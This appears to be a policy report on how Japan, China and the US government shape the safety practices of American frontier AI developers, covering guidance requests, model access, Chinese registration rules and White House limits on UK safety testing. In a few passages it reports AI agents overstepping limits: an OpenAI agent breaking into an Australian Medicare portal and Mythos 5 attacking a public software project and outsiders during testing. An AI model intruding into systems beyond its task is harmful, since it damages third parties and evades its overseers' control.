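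Japanese companies have several reasons to comply. A bank or telecoms company needs licences and approvals from the same ministry for decades. It can also lose customers through bad publicity. Officials may already have a binding law they could use instead, or may ask the Diet for one. Clifford Chance says that following the AI guidelines would also help directors show they had met their duties to the company if something went wrong.

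Some of these reasons apply only weakly to an American developer with a small office in Tokyo. OpenAI needs no AI licence to offer ChatGPT in Japan, so there is no renewal for a ministry to delay. The point about directors applies mainly to companies run under Japanese law, while boards and executives in California make OpenAI's and Anthropic's most important decisions.

The government can also influence US developers through their customers. Japanese companies that buy American models come under the same guidelines, so they have reason to ask suppliers about risks and training data. The state is also a large buyer, with a generative AI platform, GENAI, for 180,000 government employees, according to *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The plan aims to avoid excessive dependence on any one company or model, which would make it easier to switch suppliers.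 Because officials are not allowed to punish a company for refusing guidance, it would be safer to write any safety conditions into the contract from the start.

Other Japanese laws apply to American companies. In December 2025 the Japan Fair Trade Commission was planning to examine AI search services from Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and the Japanese company LY, according to Asia News Network's *Japan Fair Trade Commission to launch investigation into use of news articles* (2025). The commission suspected that some practices might abuse a dominant market position. A company is likely to take a voluntary request more seriously when the government making it can later use competition law.

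But existing law offers the least support for guidance on the gravest dangers of frontier models. The study group listed the Japanese laws relevant to each AI risk, such as criminal law for computer viruses and privacy law for the misuse of personal data. It found none for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks).

### The privacy warning to OpenAI in 2023

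Japan made its first notable request to a frontier developer in June 2023, before the AI Promotion Act. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, formally warned OpenAI about its transparency and safeguards. It asked the company not to collect sensitive personal data, such as medical histories, without consent, and to remove any such data before training. It also asked OpenAI to explain in Japanese why it used personal data.

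The request about training concerned how OpenAI built its models, so full compliance could have affected users everywhere. A notice in Japanese would have changed only how OpenAI dealt with users in Japan. It isn't clear what OpenAI changed in response to either request. It had already let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training that April, so Japan's warning did not cause that change.

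The warning was not binding, but the commission can issue binding orders under privacy law. According to Inoue and Kamata, by July 2025 it had not issued any further public warnings or taken enforcement action against AI developers. OpenAI may have satisfied the commission, or the commission may simply have chosen not to pursue the matter.

### The request over Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a tool that makes videos from written instructions, on 30 September 2025. Users soon made videos with well-known Japanese anime characters. On 6 October the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025).

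Digital minister Masaaki Taira said on television that weekend that the government wanted OpenAI to get permission before using characters, instead of waiting for their owners to object (The Japan Times, 2025). The government had also asked for a way for owners to have videos deleted, and Taira said owners needed a way to receive payment.

Akihisa Shiozaki, a senior lawmaker in the ruling party, proposed using Article 16 if nothing improved. The government could ask OpenAI for Sora 2's basic specifications, its filtering measures and its record of deleting videos, according to Neowin's *"Stop ripping off manga and anime," Japan's government warns OpenAI*. Officials would have learned much more about the product from the answers, but OpenAI could have declined to give them.

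On 3 October, three days before the Cabinet Office's request, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give rights holders more control over their characters. By 10 October OpenAI was planning stronger filters, more openness about training data and an opt-out system for owners, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2*. Japan wanted OpenAI to get owners' permission first, which these plans did not require.

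Altman made his promise to rights holders in general, not just those in Japan. Japanese anger may have influenced the change, since Altman acknowledged the country's creative influence, but the formal request came too late to have caused it. The changes also concerned what Sora 2 could depict, which has little to do with the dangers that frontier safety testing is meant to detect.

### The request over Grok

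Japan's government had studied sexual deepfakes before people began using Grok to make them on X. Sexual deepfakes and AI in hiring were the first two subjects it examined in connection with Article 16. In September 2025 it found that AI had made the deepfakes easy to produce and that the harm could spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*. It planned to keep studying the problem and consider what to do.

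On 16 January 2026 the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and had received no response. She said the government would consider every option, "including legal measures", if the situation did not improve, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama reported that one possible next step was guidance under the AI law.

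X had announced its worldwide restriction on Grok's image editing two days earlier. So many governments were acting against Grok that Japan's influence is impossible to isolate. X had changed its product without answering the Japanese government, which suggests it was responding mainly to pressure from elsewhere or to the scandal.

### Access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic at first gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group, mostly large American companies. Japan feared that attackers could use such a model against its power grid or banks. By early May it was negotiating with Anthropic for access and had ordered a review of its cybersecurity strategy, according to the OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026).

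US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, on 12 May that Japan's government and companies would get access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, also met Taira in Tokyo and promised to cooperate on defences against cyberattacks.

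On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). OpenAI had also signalled that it would supply Japan with a comparable model.

Access to Mythos is the most valuable thing Japan is known to have obtained from an American developer. Its cyber defenders can use the model to find weaknesses in important software before an attacker does. But Japan received Mythos as a user, and no public account describes a change to the model or its safeguards at Japan's request. Japan's own bargaining may have made only a modest difference, since Anthropic was expanding access in many countries at once and an American minister brought the news.

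In November 2026, Japan was preparing to seek more help of the same kind by asking American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*.

### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. It had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, roughly half as many as CAISI. J-AISI blames a shortage of specialists and limits on civil service pay for its difficulty in hiring. It also depends on many ministries and research bodies with different rules for handling information, which slows its work.

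Most of J-AISI's output helps other organisations test AI. It has published guides on what to evaluate and on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It released a free evaluation tool in September 2025 and has taken part in joint tests with institutes in other countries.

J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the only agreement with an American developer in J-AISI's 2025 report. According to Anthropic, which was then opening an office in Tokyo, the two agreed to work together on evaluation methods and to follow new trends in AI. Neither organisation mentions access to unreleased models in its account of the agreement.

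J-AISI does not appear to have tested any American model before its release. Its report from the end of March 2026 describes the British and American institutes' evaluations with companies and concludes that Japan "needs to explore" similar cooperation. At that point, J-AISI was just starting to build the facilities it would need to evaluate frontier models. Britain's testing has no legal force either, so the lack of penalties cannot explain the difference. Britain's AISI has more to offer developers, especially skilled testers who have already found serious flaws.

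The government wants to close this gap. In its December 2025 plan it promised to roughly double J-AISI's staff, and in its July 2026 plan it called for evaluations of frontier models that might threaten national security, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also wants ministries to use the results in their rules. But so far little of its AI funding has gone to governance. White & Case's figures for the draft 2026 budget show 1.1 billion yen for AI governance out of 502.7 billion yen for AI, or about 0.2%.

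### Does soft law win cooperation or ratify what companies already do?

Supporters of Japan's approach can point to its speed. The Cabinet Office contacted OpenAI six days after Sora 2 appeared, while Ofcom spent nine months investigating X without reaching even a provisional decision. The study group argued that penalties require precisely defined duties, which take time to write and are hard to adapt. It also worried that strict rules would make Japanese companies too cautious about developing AI.

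The threat of penalties could also make US developers less open. Anthropic can discuss evaluation methods with J-AISI without worrying that an admission will lead to a fine. A developer might be more willing to open an office or share a restricted model in a country where it expects friendly treatment. These advantages are plausible, but Anthropic has also worked closely with governments that can impose penalties.

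The cases give more support to the sceptics. OpenAI promised changes to Sora 2 before the Cabinet Office contacted it, X did not answer Japan's request, and Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries. There is no evidence in these cases that a company did something burdensome because Japan had asked. The December guidelines don't provide such evidence either, since they mostly recommend things that large developers already claim to do.

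Penalties might not have achieved more. South Korea can fine foreign companies for failing to appoint a representative, but OpenAI and Google had not completed that simple step six months after the law took effect. Japan's approach requires little from the government and works reasonably well when a developer wants customers, goodwill or help with security.

A system without penalties works badly when a company has something to hide. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Japanese government system, as one did in Australia, the AI Promotion Act would give OpenAI no deadline for reporting it to the government. Officials could ask about the intrusion only after learning of it, and OpenAI could take as long as it liked to answer.

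Japan could fix part of this without giving up voluntary guidance. The Diet could require companies to report serious incidents and to answer questions under Article 16 by a fixed date, with penalties only for silence or false answers. The July plan commits the government to keep reviewing the Act as frontier models become more dangerous, and the government could propose this change as part of that review.

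## Do China's rules affect US developers that do not serve China?

China's regulators can block public access to a foreign AI service, a power that Japan's AI law does not give its regulators. They also require many AI services to pass a security assessment and register. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models to the Chinese public, so these rules have little effect on them. The rules matter much more to companies such as Apple that still want Chinese customers.

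### What the Interim Measures cover

China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

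A company can be a provider even if it only offers its model through an API. Lawyers at Covington concluded on their blog, Inside Privacy, that the Measures could cover both a model's developer and the company that builds a product on it, as long as the Chinese public uses the product.

Companies, universities and research bodies fall outside the Measures if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The April 2023 draft was less clear, and Sun and Zeng asked in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* whether it would cover a service that a single Chinese company licensed for its own staff. The final version mostly settles that question, though it still doesn't define "the public". The Measures also don't cover a developer's internal agents, such as the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

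The Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit generating content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorist, violent, obscene and false content. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for example with further training, and report the matter to the authorities. The draft gave providers three months to stop the model from producing the same content again, but the final version dropped this deadline.

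For a company that serves China, the Measures cover training as well as the model's answers. Providers must use data and underlying models from legal sources, have a legal basis for using personal information, and take steps to make training data more accurate and diverse. Officials can ask them to explain where the data came from and how the algorithm works.

### Security assessment and registration

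Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It doesn't specify which services those are, but in practice providers of public chatbots register them.

A technical standard from February 2024 shows what an assessment measures. China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check the answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of those answers had to be acceptable. A service also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing by refusing everything sensitive. None of these rates measures how well a model can break into a computer network.

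By 31 October 2026, providers had registered 1,245 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to its announcement *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that use a model already on the national list. These apps must display the model's name and registration number.

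The local procedure gives Chinese companies a reason to avoid American models. A start-up can use the procedure if it builds its app on a registered model, such as Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not if it builds on an unregistered American one. The 2024 standard also directed providers that rely on another company's model to choose a registered one. The registration rules can therefore keep a US model out of Chinese apps even if nobody blocks the developer's website.

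### What Article 20 can and cannot do

If a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese law or the Measures, Article 20 directs CAC to notify other agencies, which then take "technical measures and other necessary measures", most obviously blocking the service. Inside Privacy points out that the article does not authorise Chinese regulators to audit a foreign provider, though it may press providers to comply if they want to stay in the market. China claims authority to set rules for these companies, but it enforces them by restricting access through its own network.

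If CAC decided that an American chatbot was giving illegal answers about Taiwan, it could have the chatbot blocked, and Chinese users would lose access unless they found a way around the block. The developer could keep training and testing the model, and customers elsewhere, including any who used it to attack Chinese targets, would see no difference. The developer would change the model only if it thought returning to China was worth it.

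### US developers that turn Chinese users away

OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China. Sun and Zeng recorded reports in 2023 that it had begun blocking users there to avoid coming under Chinese law. Most Chinese users already had trouble reaching foreign services, because providers asked for a foreign telephone number or the government blocked access. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers it would block API traffic from unsupported countries, including China, from 9 July. Google does not offer its Gemini models to the public in mainland China either. It closed its search engine there in 2010 after a cyberattack and a dispute over censorship.

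Anthropic has given the fullest explanation of its refusal to serve China. Its terms already excluded customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes in the ban any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A company in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a Beijing company owned 60% of it, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

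Anthropic said it made the change because Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. It added that these companies might use Claude to build tools for the military, or use its answers to train rival models through distillation. Anthropic also cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as reasons for its regional restrictions in general. The regulatory risks might include the Interim Measures, but Anthropic's detailed argument is about how the Chinese state could use Claude rather than changes it might require Anthropic to make.

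TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and described it as the first by a major US AI company to depend on who owns the customer. If Anthropic would give up that much money voluntarily, a Chinese threat to block Claude is unlikely to change how the company trains the model.

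US law also restricts access to computing power. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop companies from getting around export controls by remotely using advanced AI chips rented in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The rule took effect on 19 November.

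The new rule covers computers, not chatbot subscriptions, so developers are still largely choosing for themselves not to serve ordinary Chinese users. But chip controls would make it harder for a developer to return to China at scale and run its models close to its users.

### Apple, Microsoft and Tesla

Apple is the best test of what China can obtain from an American company that wants to stay in its market. Apple earns a significant share of its revenue in China and has lost ground there to Huawei and other local phone makers that added AI sooner. In the United States, Apple combines its own technology with ChatGPT, but it could not do so in China, where ChatGPT is unavailable.

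Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use its AI on Chinese iPhones. Apple also trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support, according to AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. CAC registered Apple's service in July 2026. Reuters expected Apple to become the first foreign company that Beijing allowed to offer its own AI model in China.

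China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) lists the registration numbers of three models for Apple's new folding phone: Apple's own, Qwen, and another Alibaba model. *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple planned to release its AI features to the public in December, about two years after their American launch. The features run on Apple's models, and users can also call on Qwen, for example to ask about a photo. The developer test version, released on 4 November, used Qwen in Siri, the writing tools and image recognition, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). Apple left its new version of Siri out of the Chinese launch.

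The Interim Measures contain no clause requiring foreign companies to offer AI with a Chinese partner, although 9to5Mac describes Chinese law that way. The registration of Apple's own model also suggests that a partner is not always required. But even Apple needed Alibaba's help and went through a long approval process.

China's demands seem to have affected only the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* summarises an earlier Bloomberg report, which said that Alibaba would filter the AI's output on devices bought in China to meet government requirements. Devices bought abroad would keep the original version. No public account describes Apple changing its models elsewhere because of Chinese rules.

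Apple's separate model also shows that a company can comply with a rule about training by training another model, without changing the one it offers elsewhere. This would cost more for a frontier model, but a developer could avoid repeating the most expensive part of the work by taking a copy of its existing weights and training it further for China.

When OpenAI cut off Chinese API traffic in July 2024, Microsoft said eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, which ran them in data centres outside the country. That October, Microsoft limited the service in mainland China to business customers. This fits the Interim Measures' exclusion for companies that do not offer AI to the public, such as a company that uses a model to draft its own reports.

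OpenAI's withdrawal was therefore less complete than its terms suggest, and China could have threatened Microsoft with the loss of some business. There is no sign that China used this threat to influence OpenAI's training or testing. Individual workers have also found ways around the developers' bans. TechNode reported in November 2026 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was tightening limits on its employees' access to Claude and to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, even for employees who paid for access themselves.

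Tesla uses different models in different countries. In the United States, its cars offer xAI's Grok. In August 2025, the terms of use for its voice assistant in China listed ByteDance's Doubao for commands such as navigation and DeepSeek for conversation. Tesla could replace Grok for Chinese drivers without asking xAI to change it.

### Labels, hacking and the rules since 2023

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must add hidden information to AI-generated files and, in many cases, a visible label. Social media platforms must check files for the hidden information and warn users when they find it. If a platform finds none but detects signs of AI, it must mark the file as suspected AI material.

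These rules can affect an image that someone made with an American model and posted on a Chinese platform. But the platform has to check and label the image, so the American developer doesn't have to do anything. A developer that did serve China could add the labels only for users there.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers foreign organisations and individuals whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can freeze their assets or impose other sanctions. The earlier law allowed sanctions only against foreigners who attacked China's critical infrastructure, such as its power and communications networks.

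This law could apply to a developer with no Chinese customers. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network during a test, Chinese officials could argue that the company had endangered the country's cybersecurity. They might have to decide whether the company was responsible for an attack that nobody had ordered, a problem that also arises under Australian criminal law. An asset freeze would have little effect on Anthropic if it had no property in China. Apple, Microsoft and Tesla have far more to lose there, but they are less likely to be running the agent.

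The same amendments added an article on AI that promises state support for research and computing and calls for better ethical rules, risk assessment and safety supervision. It mainly gives tasks to the Chinese state and sets no tests that a foreign developer must pass.

In November 2026, Chinese officials announced that they would speed up AI legislation and prepare safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, links the plan to fears that AI could escape human control. The legislation would also cover data, computing power and important uses of AI. Officials had not given a date for the standards or said which models they would cover.

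### From content control to catastrophic risk

The planned standards could change the focus of Chinese regulation. The Interim Measures are mainly about what a service tells the public. A chatbot could pass its security assessment by avoiding forbidden political subjects and still be able to help a skilled attacker, or it could fail because of its answers about Chinese history even if it were useless to attackers.

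China's national framework for AI safety, updated in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The framework is non-binding guidance, but binding standards on the same subjects would require Chinese developers to do some of the work that AISI and the American companies do now.

Even if Beijing required every developer to test for hacking ability before release, the requirement would still not reach an American company that stays out of China. The remedy under Article 20 would still be to block the company's service, which it already withholds from China. Such a requirement might matter more to Apple, which would have to assess its Chinese model, and to Alibaba.

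### Standards, open weights and diplomacy

Technical standards give China a way to influence companies it cannot regulate. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to its market regulator, whose count appears in *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua. Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses, including smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for risks in generative AI, such as deepfakes and model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model.

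International standards are generally voluntary, but governments can refer to them in rules and customers can write them into contracts. Japan's guidelines, for example, refer companies to an international standard for managing AI. If a Japanese bank asked for a standard that Chinese experts had helped write, a US developer might follow it. That would be real influence, but the number of standards doesn't measure it. Most of the 78 standards deal with particular industries, and Xinhua does not name a US developer that changed its testing to meet any of them.

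Chinese content rules have more effect abroad through open-weight models. If a developer trains a model to avoid forbidden subjects and then releases its weights, people abroad may download a model that avoids them too. Further training can undo this. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, according to the summary of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), and Chinese regulators then lose most of their control as well.

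Diplomacy has so far produced statements of principle. China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, and in November 2024 their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of this entitles Chinese officials to examine an American model. Britain's planned G20 agreement could involve both countries, but American developers would probably face its terms through their own government rather than Beijing.

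### Competition with Chinese developers

China may influence American safety practice more by building good models than by regulating foreign ones. A developer that expects a Chinese rival to catch up has a reason to release its next model sooner and test it less. It may also conclude that strict safeguards achieve little if people can download a similar model without them. American developers' absence from China may have strengthened this rivalry. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bans Chinese-owned entities* (2025) links the growth of Chinese models to the lack of OpenAI's products there.

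OpenAI's policy allows for this kind of pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The policy applies to any competitor, whether American or Chinese.

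The timing of OpenAI's o3-mini model is poor evidence that Chinese competition shortened the company's tests. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and o3-mini appeared on 31 January. But three days before R1 came out, Altman had already announced that OpenAI would release o3-mini in about two weeks, and had thanked the outside researchers who had tested its safety.

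OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is better evidence. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve with the weights. It then compared the results with those of other open models, including Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly, but not substantially, to the biological abilities already available. This finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

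OpenAI thus judged whether a release was safe partly by comparing it with Chinese models. But competition did not always make OpenAI hurry. Altman had postponed gpt-oss in July to allow more safety tests, even though Chinese companies were already releasing strong open models.

Anthropic's decisions also suggest that developers are not simply racing to release models. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, even though rivals in the US and China were building stronger models. American companies also compete fiercely with one another, often for the same customers, so it is hard to tell how much of any hurry comes from China. Competition very probably affects these developers more than Chinese law does, but the law has had very little visible effect on them.

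Rivalry with China can be a reason for more safety work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly favoured technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success. When Anthropic tightened its ban, it also called for rigorous tests of abilities that America's adversaries could exploit. A developer worried about Chinese spies stealing its weights has good reason to improve its security, which would also make it harder for criminals to steal them.

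## How does the US government help or block foreign regulators?

The US government can enforce its rules against frontier developers at home, which no foreign regulator can do. It has both helped and hindered foreign regulators. American officials helped AISI begin testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2024, but two years later the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The US government has also used tariffs and trade talks to oppose foreign digital rules, with little visible effect so far on AI rules.

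### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given similar American organisations access, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, but has looser safeguards so that approved specialists can use it for cybersecurity and biology work.

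Anthropic does not appear to have explained why it left AISI out. It wrote in the launch announcement, which Jones quotes, that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. This suggests that the government had some say over who received the model, but the announcement concerns customers more than government testers.

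The Cabinet Office responded only that AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic. But Ticong cites a Financial Times report that officials in Whitehall and AISI were concerned, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

OpenAI acted differently that week. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and classifies as having "critical" cybersecurity capability.

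### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

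President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to *США уступили Британии* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the British and American coverage. He was objecting to foreign oversight in general, so better security in the United States would not resolve his objection.

The evidence for the request is good, but it comes from anonymous sources. Politico relied on a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. When reporters asked, both companies refused to discuss the request and the White House did not reply. AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is better established, because the institute's director, Henry de Zoete,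 acknowledged it.

It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. Politico treated the handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request. Kommersant also wrote that Anthropic limited AISI's access after receiving the request, but dated the request to late September, more than three weeks after the launch. Kommersant's two claims cannot both be right. The request could explain the decision if officials approached Anthropic in August. If they did so only in late September, Anthropic must have acted on an earlier understanding or for its own reasons.

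### The reversal, and the models released since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters, in a report published by The Straits Times, said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. According to Kommersant's summary, the Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, for the reversal and expected AISI to receive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release.

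Narayan said publicly that month that AISI would keep its access, which supports the story, though he had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as settled. The administration's reasons for changing course are less clear. Reuters saw a softer attitude toward international safety work, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

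AISI and Anthropic both continued to study why Mythos 5 had attacked a public software project in July. AISI published its inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), on 23 October, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Mythos 5 was an older model by then, so this work does not show that AISI was receiving new ones.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply to use Mythos through recently expanded programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes findings by METR, so Anthropic still used outside testers, but this does not establish whether AISI was one of them. There is also no clear evidence of whether AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The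 reversal restored the companies' freedom to share models, and Narayan's assurance described what he expected rather than a test that had taken place.

### "Every new frontier model"

The official's description of the policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's record. Ticong points out that AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected US organisations after a government review. AISI's July tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, just weeks after OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

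| Model, in 2026 | Who could use it at first | Did AISI test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Selected organisations, mostly American | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected US organisations, after a US review | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | Partners approved by the US government | Yes, by July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Selected US organisations | Not before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | OpenAI's customers | Yes, before release |
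| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | The companies' customers | Reportedly not before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Vetted organisations | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's customers | Unclear |

The entry for 22 September is based on Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which links Politico's report to the models launched that day. Neither company had replied to questions when the article appeared.

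The official may have meant only that American agencies review models first, in which case AISI could have tested Mythos 5 and Astra after they finished. But under that policy alone, AISI should have been able to receive Mythos 5.1 by the time American customers did, since the US review was presumably over. The stated aim of securing US systems might justify a longer wait, because American defenders would need time to use the model to find and repair weaknesses. But that aim would not explain why AISI could test Astra, which OpenAI rated as critical in cybersecurity.

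Alternatively, the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the administration met technology leaders on 4 August to finalise a pre-release security review of models. A stricter practice could have followed that meeting, although Astra, released a month later, is again the exception.

Anthropic's own caution may explain the difference between the two companies. It had paused some external cyber evaluations after its model attacked outsiders during AISI's July test, but it didn't stop all outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that METR's findings supported the company's view of how much the model could speed up AI research. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the administration had made its preference known and Anthropic, already wary of tests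 with weakened safeguards, had little reason to resist. That remains a guess until someone publishes the request and its date.

### The export order of June 2026

The administration had already gone beyond requests in June, when it imposed an export control order on Anthropic that kept Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from foreign nationals. According to Jones, the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic pulled both models, according to Gold's CNN article *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

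Export controls are binding law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a particular product by writing to one company, without first making a general rule. A person who wilfully breaks these controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

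The controls apply less clearly to a foreigner who only uses a model running on an American server. The law developed around things that cross a border, and a chatbot user in London receives the model's answers but not its weights. AISI receives more, including non-public details of safeguards, some of which might count as controlled technology. An order covering every foreign national could stop Anthropic from working with AISI's British staff unless the government granted an exception.

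Developers would also find it hard to apply such an order only to foreigners. They usually know a customer's country from an address or internet connection, but seldom know the person's nationality. They may also employ foreign engineers. This helps explain why an order about foreigners could lead a company to withdraw a model from everyone.

### Requests that companies may feel unable to refuse

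About two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later asked for models to be held back from AISI. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that within hours of OpenAI's announcement on 26 June, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

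OpenAI could legally have refused. An executive order Trump signed that month called for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. But OpenAI's executives said the process did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The companies were therefore following requests without a published procedure setting out what the government could ask or how long a review could last.

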